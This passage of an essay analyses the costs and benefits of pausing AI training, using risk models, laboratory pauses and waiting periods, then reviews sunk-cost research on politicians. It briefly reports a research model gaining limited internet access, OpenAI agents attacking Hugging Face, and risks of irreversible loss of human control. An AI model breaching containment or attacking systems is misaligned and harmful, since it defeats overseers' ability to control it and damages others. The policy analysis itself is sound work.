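Gans's argument is good against keeping existing AI away from ordinary users. It is much weaker against a pause in training, because people would keep using the current models and learning from them. It also assumes that society survives the harm and can act on the lesson. Gans had in mind lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and set aside the concern that far more capable AI could cause a catastrophe.

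Society can also prepare for harm instead of waiting to find out about it. If better defenses against cyberattacks and fraud cut the damage from $3 billion to $2 billion, the 21 percent limit would rise to about 34 percent. Gans also suggests paying for research into alternative AI designs, so that a safer one is available if the dominant one proves harmful.

### How much safety a pause could buy

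Li Gan's model covers AI development from the point when AI can fully automate software engineering to the point when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This takes 18 months at full speed. The model includes the risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control.

Gan separates the danger of having a model from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. At any moment the danger per month is

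(*h* + *kv*) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the monthly danger from operating the current model, *k* is the danger from each unit of progress, and *v* is the speed of progress. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.7 to it halves both dangers. A pause reduces *v* to zero, which removes the danger of advancing but not the danger from the current model. Gan compares this to a climber who stops and is safe from the next stretch of rock but still exposed to the weather.

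In one of his policies, a laboratory spends a year using all its compute for safety research, then develops stronger models on its original schedule, delayed by a year. By then its compute has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the laboratory can use the rest for more safety research.

| Policy | Risk of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years | Value of services lost over two years |
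|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | None | None |
| A year of safety research, then all spare compute for safety | 2% | 13% | 100% |
| The same, if safety research is 31% less productive | 8% | 13% | 100% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of compute for safety | 8% | 4.1% | About half |

The 13 percent loss over five years is worse than it sounds, because customers would get nothing for 30 months. The figure is low only because AI services become far more valuable toward the end of the period. Few laboratories could survive 30 months without customers unless investors or a government paid their bills. The shorter policy is easier to imagine, but it leaves no margin if safety research makes less progress than hoped.

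The inputs are judgments. The 18 months and the 75 percent risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan set the productivity of safety research using the group's view, from the same example, that strict regulation could cut the risk to about 40 percent. He notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent.

If the risk at full speed were 10 percent and nothing else changed, the policy that leaves an 8 percent risk in the table's third row would leave about 0.6 percent. Customers would give up the same services for a reduction of about 9 percentage points instead of 67. Cutting extinction-level risk by 9 points could still be worth a great deal, but the case for the policy would depend much more on how people value the lost services.

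### Why an early month is worth more

The benefit of one more month's pause in Gan's model is approximately

*mA* − *w*,

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in the month, *A* is all the danger still ahead, and *w* is the danger of keeping the current model for another month. At the start, a month of safety research at the usual rate removes about 8 percent of all later danger, while the weak initial model adds almost none.

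That benefit shrinks as models improve, because the current model becomes more dangerous to keep and less danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. From about month 16 of the 18, a month's pause does more harm than good. The change comes so late because progress speeds up sharply, and three-quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. If the laboratory moves its development compute to safety research, a pause remains useful until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, a pause remains useful only until month 14.8.

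Bostrom's preference for a later pause can be right under other assumptions. Suppose safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies to the final models. The best time to begin a year's pause is then month 9. Pausing then cuts the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for pausing immediately. The extra three points are a small gain, especially since nobody would know for certain when month 9 had arrived.

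### What the laboratories' pauses achieved

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. The company was worried about cybersecurity. Little is known about what the pause achieved, and it didn't prevent another security failure about a month later.

After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI began a broader pause and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the resulting changes. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

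An eleven-day pause is far too short to learn whether advanced AI is safe in general, but it can be long enough to repair a specific fault. OpenAI knew what had gone wrong and could resume once it had fixed it. So far, the public evidence that the repairs work comes mainly from OpenAI.

Anthropic's delay had a different purpose. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, the CEO, as saying that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said that no incident had prompted the decision.

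There is a good economic reason to improve security before building the next model. Theft of a model's weights is irreversible because the company can't get back what thieves have copied, and waiting to build the model avoids that risk in the meantime. It won't be clear until at least January whether six weeks will be enough to protect the next model.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is low because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can begin its training run in January with better methods than it had in November.

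The delay hardly slows progress, so it would do little to postpone dangerous AI, but it could leave time to improve security before training starts. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would instead require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

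A waiting period has more effect than a single delay because it applies to every new model. The next table shows estimates from two analyses of how far it would push back important stages of AI progress.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
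| 60 days | About 2 months for 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months for 60–90 days | 126 days |

The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so the two analyses are not independent evidence. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hoped for in September, because researchers can continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

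Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day promise almost too inadequate for words. He had compared Amodei's original plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thinks slowing only to 85 would have been more accurate.

Waiting periods may also add time at the wrong stage. Gan tested a much longer waiting period, in which laboratories do their research with models from 21 months earlier. This delay slows progress most near the end, when keeping a powerful model is most dangerous. Across ten sets of assumptions about safety research, its effect ranged from raising the risk of catastrophe by 12 percentage points to lowering it by 36. A year's pause near the beginning, with development compute moved to safety research, lowered the risk in all ten cases, by 21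 to 68 points.

A company can't easily pause for a year on its own. The employees' letter from July, which the website *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) now lists with 1,386 signatures, warns that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

### The cost of idle chips

A pause costs a laboratory what its chips could still have earned. The chip in the earlier example earned $1.50 an hour after running costs, so a laboratory that switched it off for a year would give up about $13,000.

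A laboratory would rarely have to leave a chip idle during a pause, because the chip could serve customers instead, even at a lower rent. If the laboratory used it for safety research, it would give up the full $1.50 an hour but get the research in return.

Idle chips also lose value because better ones keep arriving. Suppose a laboratory owns $10 billion of new chips that will last three to six years. Whether or not anyone uses them, they lose $50–100 million in value in 11 days and about $190–380 million in six weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic probably wasted much less than that for each $10 billion of chips they had, because OpenAI stopped work only on its most capable models and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research.

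Advance notice makes a pause cheaper. A laboratory that knows in January about a pause in December has time to order fewer chips or find customers for the ones it has, which it could not do with a day's notice. That is another reason for governments to announce in advance what would trigger a pause.

### Catching up afterward

A pause can delay AI development by less than its own length, because companies may keep adding compute while they wait. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, and four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. A laboratory that stopped development for the first year would therefore resume at twice its original speed. By his formula, it would reach the final stage after about 23 months instead of 18, a delay of about five months. If the year's pause began in month 12, the delay would be about nine months.

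Catching up isn't necessarily dangerous in this model. A year-long pause at the start would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, even if the laboratory learned nothing during it. The laboratory would wait while its AI model was weak, then catch up by spending less time with each of the dangerous models that followed. The same pause would raise the risk if it began after month 12.8.

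That result depends on the assumption that each step forward is equally dangerous at any speed. If people make more mistakes when they hurry, rapid catch-up after a pause could cancel or outweigh the benefit. The AI Futures Project has warned that chips left unused under an international agreement could lead to extremely fast progress once the agreement ended.

Gan's low-risk policies avoid this problem because the laboratory returns to its original pace after the pause and uses the extra compute for safety. A pause that expires without further conditions would not guarantee that. A moratorium on building data centers would slow the growth of compute, but it would also block those intended for harmless purposes. Limiting how fast models improve after the pause would address the problem more directly.

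### Speed limits that can change

A pause is a special case of the adjustable cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo studied, in which the cap allows no advance. The regulator could lift the pause by raising the cap a little at a time, so that unused compute doesn't lead to a sudden jump.

Some side effects appear only when many people use a technology, and some of those also take time to appear. A trial can miss them if it is too brief or too small. Increasing use gradually gives the regulator a chance to find them.

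The cap also has an advantage over a fixed-length pause. Suppose a government announces a two-year pause, and after one year researchers show that the models are safe. The government then has good reason to break its promise, and companies that expect this will prepare to restart early. Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that, among the rules with the best worst-case results, an adjustable cap is the only one a regulator would never have reason to replace. They compare only future results and treat what companies have already paid as sunk.

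The proof assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society, which a real one facing elections and lobbyists may not. It also leaves open where the cap should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Koh and Sanguanmoo thought the world might still be some distance from needing a cap. They judged that the pause proposed in 2023 had been premature, since continued progress had taught people a great deal without doing significant harm.

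### Does a temporary ban end?

A temporary ban can last much longer than its supporters intended, but one moratorium on genetic research ended quickly. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because the experiments might produce bacteria that resisted antibiotics or spread cancer genes. They also called for an international meeting early the next year to decide what to do.

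At that meeting, held in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions matched to each experiment's risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

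The moratorium had a review date, and its reviewers understood the experiments and wanted to do them. It also covered a small field with little money at stake. AI companies have much more to lose by waiting and to gain by cheating. The example therefore shows that a scientific pause can end on reasonable terms, but it is weak evidence that AI companies would obey one.

California's ban on new nuclear power plants shows the opposite danger. The state adopted it in 1976 to last until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of highly radioactive waste. Almost 50 years later, the country still had no permanent disposal site for this waste and the ban was still in force. Californians could not end it by making their own plants safer, because the condition depended on the federal government.

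A pause in AI training could get stuck in the same way if it lasted until researchers proved that superintelligence was safe, since nobody knows what would count as proof. A better condition would specify the tests and who judges them. A sunset clause would also help, although a divided legislature might let the pause lapse while the danger remained. People who think a catastrophe is likely will reasonably prefer the risk that a pause lasts too long to the risk that it ends too soon.

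### Pilots and staged release

A pilot can provide much of the information that full use would, while risking a fraction of the damage. Suppose the figures in Gans's example are the yearly benefits and damage from using chatbots in all of a country's schools, and there is a 40 percent chance that the chatbots are harmful. In his model, trying them in 5 percent of schools would give only a 5 percent chance of discovering the harm. But a well-designed trial in hundreds of schools can measure the average effect on pupils almost as well as a national program. The next table assumes that such a trial has an 80 percent chance of discovering any harm.

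| First-year decision | Expected gain if schools can drop chatbots | Expected gain if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots in all schools | $340 million | −$380 million |
| Use them in no schools | $0 | $0 |
| Run a trial in 5% of schools | $390 million | $360 million |

The trial is the best choice in both cases. It makes little difference whether schools can drop chatbots, because even if they can't, only 5 percent of schools would have to keep them. This answers much of Gans's objection to delay, since a country can learn by using AI without using it everywhere.

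The lessons of the trial have to apply on a larger scale. Tewari makes this point about businesses, arguing that advice to "start small" is incomplete unless the skills gained carry over to full deployment. A company that tries a chatbot with three enthusiastic employees may learn little about how the other 3,000 would use it. Small trials can also miss effects that depend on everybody using AI at once, such as what happens to university admissions when every applicant has a chatbot write the essay.

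Staged release applies the same idea to a new model. A company might let its own staff use the model first, then a few customers, then the public, with a chance to stop before each step. OpenAI says it now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Each stage is a real option on the next one, and that option is worth most when the next stage is hard to reverse. A company can quickly remove a chatbot from its own website, but it can't recall model weights that people have downloaded.

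Companies may already time their releases this way. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models AI releases as a mix of frequent small updates that a company can reverse and rarer major changes that it can't easily undo. The model predicts that a company will publish less about its work shortly before a major change. If that is right, outsiders will get less information when they need it most, which is a reason to require safety reports on a fixed schedule.

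Staged release can't prevent harm that happens before the first stage. The OpenAI model that reached the internet in September was still a research model, so a careful plan for releasing it to customers would not have helped. For that kind of danger, the stages have to start with training, with limits on what a model can reach while the company finds out what the model can do.

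## Whether politicians reason from sunk costs

A pilot, a review or a stopping condition is useful only if the people in charge will stop when the results are bad. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people stop in such cases, mostly with students and imaginary companies. Political scientists have since put a similar problem to several hundred serving politicians.

### Responsibility for a bad decision

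In 1976, the organizational psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to act as the finance chief of a company that was giving $10 million in research money to one of its two divisions. Half the students chose the division themselves, and the others learned that an earlier executive had chosen it. All then read five years of results, good for some students and bad for others, and divided another $20 million between the divisions.

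Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million. The other groups gave the chosen division roughly $8–9 million.

Staw's experiment found that students who felt responsible for choosing a division escalated their commitment to it. Every student's company had already spent the same $10 million, so past spending can't explain the difference between the groups, though people often cite the experiment as evidence of the sunk-cost fallacy. The students who felt responsible may have wanted to justify their choice. They may also have chosen the division because they believed in it, and still believed in it after five bad years.

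The result has not replicated consistently. When Singer and Singer repeated the failing-investment condition in the 1980s, their 96 participants gave the failing project 46 percent of the money, compared with about 65 percent in Staw's experiment. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists a failed attempt from 2021 and one with mixed results from 2022.

### Theater tickets and an unfinished airplane

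The best-known experiments on sunk costs come from *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), in which Arkes and Blumer varied how much people had already paid. In one, they sold season tickets for a university theater at a randomly assigned price of $15, $13 or $8. They then counted how many tickets 54 of the buyers used, leaving out six who had bought tickets as couples.

Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, and both discount groups used about 3.3. Over the last five plays the groups did not differ significantly. The evidence is good in that people spent real money and the researchers observed what they did. But the sample was small, and the early difference passed only a lenient statistical test. A $2 discount also reduced attendance about as much as a $7 one, which is odd.

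Another experiment is closer to a government's problem. Students imagined running an airline company that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on developing a plane that radar can't detect. A rival then began selling a faster and cheaper one, and the students decided whether to spend the last $1 million. Other students imagined that the company had spent nothing and decided whether to start developing such a plane.

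| Situation | Cost still to pay | Total cost of the plane | Students who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plane is 90% finished | $1 million | $10 million | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Nobody has started the plane | $1 million | $1 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Nobody has started the plane | $10 million | $10 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |

The difference is very large, but the rows differ in more than past spending. In the second row, $1 million buys a plane that might well be worse. In the third, the company pays ten times as much for the same plane. By the completion rule, a project that needs only another $1 million is a better prospect than one that needs $10 million. To isolate the effect of the sunk cost, Arkes and Blumer would have needed a group told that the company had received the 90-percent-finished plane as a gift.

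In one experiment, students imagined having paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin on the same weekend. They expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, but 33 of 61 chose Michigan. In a later version, a radio station offered either trip as a free prize, and 44 of 86 students still chose the $100 trip. The two shares, 54 and 51 percent, are so close that sunk costs probably explain little of the original choice. Many students may have thought that a more expensive trip must be better.

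### Optimism about the project

Suppose a government has spent $70 million on a data center that would cost another $30 million to finish and would then be worth only $20 million. An official who wrongly expects it to be worth $40 million would finish it out of optimism. One who accepts the $20 million figure but finishes it because of the $70 million already spent commits the sunk-cost fallacy. A better forecast would change only the first official's decision.

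The two mistakes can be linked, because spending money on a project may make people more hopeful about it. Arkes and Blumer asked new groups of students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41 percent among students told that their company had nearly finished the plane, and 34 percent among those told that it would be starting from nothing. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether higher hopes made people continue or people raised their hopes to justify continuing. Some of the gap may also be reasonable, since less can still go wrong with a nearly finished plane.

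If failure brings in nothing, a 41 percent chance of success justifies spending another $1 million as long as a successful plane would be worth more than about $2.4 million. Starting a $10 million project with a 34 percent chance of success would require the plane to be worth about $29 million. The students didn't know what a successful plane would be worth, so many who chose to finish may have been making a sensible bet.

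### When the money is real

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 100 results from studies published between 1976 and 2013. In decisions about whether to continue a project, past spending raised people's willingness to do so by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, a moderate effect. If willingness follows a bell curve, a typical person with a sunk cost was more willing to continue than about 67 percent of people without one.

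The results varied widely, though, and most came from hypothetical scenarios. Only three samples consisted of non-students familiar with economic decisions. Roth and colleagues also describe a field experiment in Zambia, where researchers sold households a water purifier at different prices and found no consistent sign that people who had paid more used it more.

In *Searching for the sunk cost fallacy* (Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues, 2007), people played a computer game in which they dug for treasure on islands. Moving to a new island cost either a lot or a little, and players who reasoned from sunk costs would dig longer on islands that had been expensive to reach. The researchers varied eleven features of the game, including how it displayed the costs and whether players knew an island's value on arrival, but the effect stayed surprisingly small.

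A later experiment produced the opposite effect. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (2022), Negrini, Riedl and Wibral asked people to decide whether to add money to a project after a first investment. The larger the first investment, the less likely people were to continue. The researchers found the usual sunk-cost effect in hypothetical scenarios. According to an earlier version of the study, *Still in search of the sunk cost bias* (2020), even people with a strong bias in the scenarios showed the opposite pattern in the investment task.

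People's stated choices about an imaginary project can be a poor predictor of what they do when the decision has consequences.

### The experiment with politicians

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues asked 382 politicians and 4,415 citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel to make the same hypothetical decision. The politicians answered on tablets and laptops during face-to-face interviews, while the citizens took an online survey.

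*Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* gives the exact wording of the scenario. In the scenario, the government put $500 million into a loan program for small businesses five years ago, expecting to get it all back. The program is about to end and has returned either $450 million or $300 million, depending on the version. The department that runs it wants another $100 million to help businesses that are struggling to repay. Officials forecast that within a year this will recover both the new money and the whole shortfall. Participants voted for or against the extension. Half of them also read that an election was a month away and that reporters were asking how they would vote.

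| Group or version | Politicians in favor | Citizens in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 84% | 71% |
| Belgium | 85% | 69% |
| Canada | 75% | 60% |
| Israel | 90% | 84% |
| The program is $50 million short | 86% | 72% |
| The program is $200 million short | 81% | 70% |
| No mention of an election | 86% | 72% |
| An election is a month away | 81% | 70% |

The gap of 13 percentage points between politicians and citizens is too large to be chance, although the smaller gap in Israel could be. Politicians are older and more often male, but that doesn't explain the 13-point gap, because most of the differences in Sheffer and colleagues' experiments remained when they compared politicians with citizens of similar age and sex.

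Political views explain only a little of the gap between politicians and citizens. The Canadian sample overrepresented the left-leaning New Democratic Party, which held only a third of the seats but accounted for 27 of the 46 federal members interviewed. Even among politicians who were more skeptical of government intervention, though, 81 percent supported the extension, compared with 87 percent of other politicians and 71 percent of citizens.

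Two of the researchers concluded in *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (Good Authority, 2018) that politicians feel a stronger pull toward the sunk-cost fallacy than ordinary citizens do. The experiment doesn't establish that, because under the completion rule anyone who believes the officials' forecast should vote for the extension. Spending $100 million brings back $300 million if the program is $200 million short, and $150 million if it is $50 million short.

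People might reasonably doubt the forecast, since the same program had already missed its target. If the extra money either works as promised or returns nothing, the extension is worthwhile when its chance of working is above one in three with the large shortfall, or above two in three with the small one. A bigger past loss therefore comes with a bigger possible gain, and their effects can't be separated. A bigger loss is also a reason to trust the officials less.

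Politicians' support was 5 points lower when the program had lost more, a difference that could be chance. If attachment to past losses were driving the vote, support should have been higher. The experiment does show that politicians are more willing than citizens to put money into a struggling program when officials promise that it will recover. They may be more optimistic, more trusting of officials or more used to voting for programs. To find out whether past spending matters, the researchers would need to offer some politicians a new program with the same cost and forecast but no history.

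Three other experiments in the project help show how politicians differ from citizens. In one, 154 politicians chose between a safe and a risky response to a disease. The outcomes were the same in both versions of the question, but 41 percent took the risk when the description emphasized lives saved, and 80 percent did when it emphasized deaths. Among citizens, the share rose almost as much, from 36 to 71 percent. This fits prospect theory, the 1979 account of risky choices by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, on which Thaler based his explanation of sunk costs. In that theory, people gamble to avoid a sure loss, and canceling a project can look like a sure loss.

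Politicians were only slightly more attached than citizens to an existing economic plan, with 67 percent of politicians and 64 percent of citizens choosing it. The two groups were also about equally impatient. Offered $10 million for a community center within six months, politicians wanted an average of $14.3 million to wait two years, and citizens wanted $14.6 million.

### From a survey answer to a budget vote

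A legislator in a real budget vote has staff, a party leader and constituents who want the money. Sunk-cost reasoning could be weaker there, because staff can recalculate the costs, or stronger, because canceling a project embarrasses its sponsors. The politicians in the survey were not personally responsible for the imaginary loan program, so the experiment did not test the effect of personal responsibility, which Staw studied.

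Experiments with real money don't settle the matter either. A participant who has lost part of her own payment may become cautious with the rest, but a legislator spends other people's money. The results from Negrini and colleagues therefore don't show that politicians abandon expensive projects too readily.

Budget records show that governments rarely cancel projects after many years of spending, but this pattern can appear even if nobody reasons from sunk costs. Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, made this objection to a study that had reported the sunk-cost fallacy in humans, mice and rats. They attributed the apparent effect to attrition bias, a distortion that arises when the cases that drop out differ from those that remain.

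Suppose a government starts 800 projects, half of them good and half bad. Each year it reviews the remaining projects, considering only future costs and benefits, and cancels half of the bad ones. In the first year it cancels 200 projects, or 25 percent of the total. In the second year it cancels 100 of the remaining 600, or 17 percent. By the fourth year it cancels 25 of 450, or about 6 percent. Cancellations become rarer as spending builds up, but only because most of the bad projects have already been cancelled.

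### Three questions for a public argument

Three questions help to show whether a politician's argument rests on past spending, though they can't show what the politician privately thinks.

- Would the argument change if the asset had been a gift?
- Would it change if the past sum were twice as large and the future stayed the same?
- Does it name future costs and benefits that somebody can check?

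One test of whether a politician is reasoning from sunk costs is whether the argument for finishing a project would still hold if the half-built asset had been a gift. This removes the past spending but leaves the asset. If the argument then fails, the politician was relying on the spending itself. The one respectable reason to do so is the wish to redeem a real sacrifice.

When a speaker stresses how much money is involved, a useful test is to double the sum. "We have spent $4 billion" should be no more persuasive than "we have spent $2 billion" if nothing else changes. Often something else does change. A project that has cost twice as much as planned will probably go over budget again, but that is a reason to raise the estimate of the remaining cost.

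An argument that doesn't rely on past spending can still be bad, so it also needs to include claims that people can check. "This will secure our future" doesn't rely on past spending, since it would be just as true if the project had been a gift, but no auditor could test it.

Two senators appealed explicitly to sunk costs in speeches in 1981, when Congress was considering whether to keep paying for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project in the American South. Arkes and Blumer quote Jeremiah Denton, who said that ending a project with $1.1 billion invested would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Jim Sasser said that stopping so late would be "a serious waste of funds already invested".

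Denton's argument fails all three tests. If a foreign government had paid the $1.1 billion, he could not have said that stopping the project would mishandle taxpayers' dollars. Sasser's mention of the late stage could have led to a good argument, because a project near completion may need little more money. But the finished waterway cost about $2 billion, so nearly half the money was still unspent. It opened a few years later and carried far less cargo than its supporters had forecast.

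Both senators may have had other motives, such as jobs in their home states. Arkes and Blumer point out that the choice of argument is still revealing, since the senators presumably expected it to persuade people.

Congress heard similar pleas in 2011, when it considered canceling the James Webb Space Telescope, which was late and far over budget. An opinion article in National Review uses the telescope to illustrate how sunk costs influence politics, because unused research feels wasted. Webb has since been a great scientific success, which shows that a project can be worth finishing even when some of its defenders appeal to past spending, a bad reason to continue.

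Good Authority's example from 2017 is less clear. Trump reportedly asked Republican senators how they could fail to repeal President Obama's health care law after promising to do so for years, and said they would look like "dopes". The two researchers thought he seemed to be committing the sunk-cost fallacy. But a broken promise can lose a party votes at the next election, which is a future cost, although it falls on the party and not the public.

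### What politicians say about AI

Explicit appeals to money already spent seem rare in the debate over AI. The most prominent arguments for building are about growth or competition with China, and the main arguments against it are about electricity bills, water, jobs and safety. The next table applies the three questions to arguments from both sides, with Denton's for comparison.

| Speaker | Argument | Depends on past spending? | What someone could check |
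|---|---|---|---|
| Denton, 1981 | Stopping the waterway would mishandle the $1.1 billion invested | Yes | Nothing about the future |
| Trump, 2026 | Whoever wins AI wins | No | How much second place would be worth |
| Sacks, 2026 | Stopping AI would halt the economy | No | How far output would fall |
| Pingree, 2026 | Data centers raise energy costs and strain the grid | No | Electricity bills with and without them |
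| Trump, 2025 | Subsidies for chip factories have achieved nothing, so Congress should cancel them | Partly | Whether more subsidies would lead to more factories |

An argument about the future can still be wrong, as Sacks's exaggerated claim shows. Trump's claim about winning is harder to test because he didn't say what winning means or when the race ends.

A British supercomputer project shows how past spending can have a small bearing on a later decision. In August 2024 the new Labour government dropped its predecessor's plan for an £800 million supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, saying that nobody had set aside the money. The university had already spent £31 million on a building to house it. In June 2025 the government announced up to £750 million for a supercomputer at Edinburgh. If that computer would otherwise have needed a new £31 million building, using the empty one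 would save about 4 percent of the computer's cost. That saving could tip a close decision, and it would be the same if a donor had paid for the building.

Appeals to sunk costs might be rare so far because private companies have paid for most AI data centers, so politicians have little public money to defend. The boom is also recent, and supporters who still expect large benefits don't need to cite past spending. Denton and Sasser, by contrast, were defending a project in trouble. If AI revenue disappoints, politicians may make similar speeches, especially in places that have paid for power lines or given up tax revenue.

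### Past losses are no reason to stop

Opponents of a project can make the same mistake in reverse, by treating money already spent as a reason to stop. An opponent might say, "We have already wasted $2 billion on this supercomputer, so not another dollar." But if another $500 million would produce a machine worth $800 million, stopping would forgo a net gain of $300 million.

In his March 2025 speech to Congress, Trump gave both good and bad arguments against chip subsidies. He said that they had achieved nothing and that Congress should use whatever was left to reduce the national debt. He was right to focus on what was left, since Congress could save only money it had not yet paid out. But past failure supports his conclusion only if it is evidence that further subsidies would fail too. He also claimed that companies would build American factories to avoid tariffs, a prediction that people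 can check.

Past losses are often good evidence about future results. A drilling company that finds a dry well, for example, learns something about the rest of the field. Roth and colleagues mention a 1990 study in which petroleum geologists, who were familiar with the kind of decision they faced, showed no sunk-cost effect. The geologists probably treated each failed well as evidence about the next one.

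Past spending can also make people reject a good new offer. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running a printing company that had just spent $200,000. A bankrupt competitor then offered them a fast, cheap-to-run printing press for $10,000. Of the students told that the money had gone on trucks, 77 percent said they would buy the press, compared with only 53 percent of those told it had gone on another press, even though the offer promised both groups the same percentage improvement. Similarly, a government that has just paid for one AI system could turn down a better one because buying it would make the first purchase look like a waste.

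### What helps

Teaching people about sunk costs doesn't seem to help much. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to economics students who had covered sunk costs that semester, and 33 percent chose the more expensive trip, compared with 36 percent of psychology students who had never taken economics. Roth and colleagues found no significant benefit from familiarity with economics across the studies they combined, although in one of them accountants and business students made better decisions than psychology students.

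It is more promising to give later decisions to someone who wasn't responsible for the original one. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this in a working organization and found conditional support for it. The effect may be modest, however. When Arkes and Blumer described the unfinished plane as another company's project, 64 percent of students would still finish it, down from 85 percent.

A reviewer who had no part in a project can also be too eager to cancel it. A new government loses little by dropping inherited plans and may gain by blaming its predecessor for the waste. Britain soon revived the Edinburgh supercomputer project, which suggests that cancelling it may have been hasty, though the government's finances and priorities had also changed. An audit office that answers to neither party would be a better reviewer than the next minister.

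Publicity alone is a weak remedy. In the experiment with politicians, the approaching election and the reporters' questions lowered support for the extension by 5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Itamar Simonson and Peter Nye found in 1992 that people who had to account for their decisions were less prone to the sunk-cost effect, but many of their participants were business students trained to avoid it. The effect may also depend on what people have to account for. Having to explain how she decided gives an official a reason to get the calculation right, but if she will be judged only on whether the project succeeds, she has a reason to continue it.

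There is better evidence for stopping rules set in advance. Simonson and Staw reported in 1992 that people put less money into a losing course of action if they had set minimum targets and missing them would trigger a change. Roth and colleagues cite other research in which people became less committed to a project once it went over budget.

Automatically cancelling a project when its total spending reaches a limit can itself be a sunk-cost mistake. Suppose a law cancels a supercomputer once its cost reaches $3 billion. If the machine then needs only another $200 million and will be worth $800 million, cancelling it forfeits $600 million. The $3 billion limit should instead trigger an independent review. For a training run, a dangerous test result would be a better trigger than the amount spent.

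Whoever carries out the review also needs a better forecast than the one from the department asking for money. The politicians who voted to extend the loan program had only the officials' assurance that it would recover every dollar. An outside forecaster could have told them how often similar programs recovered after a shortfall of that size. Listing other uses for the money should also help, since Roth and colleagues note that people reminded of such alternatives are less likely to persist with a failing project.
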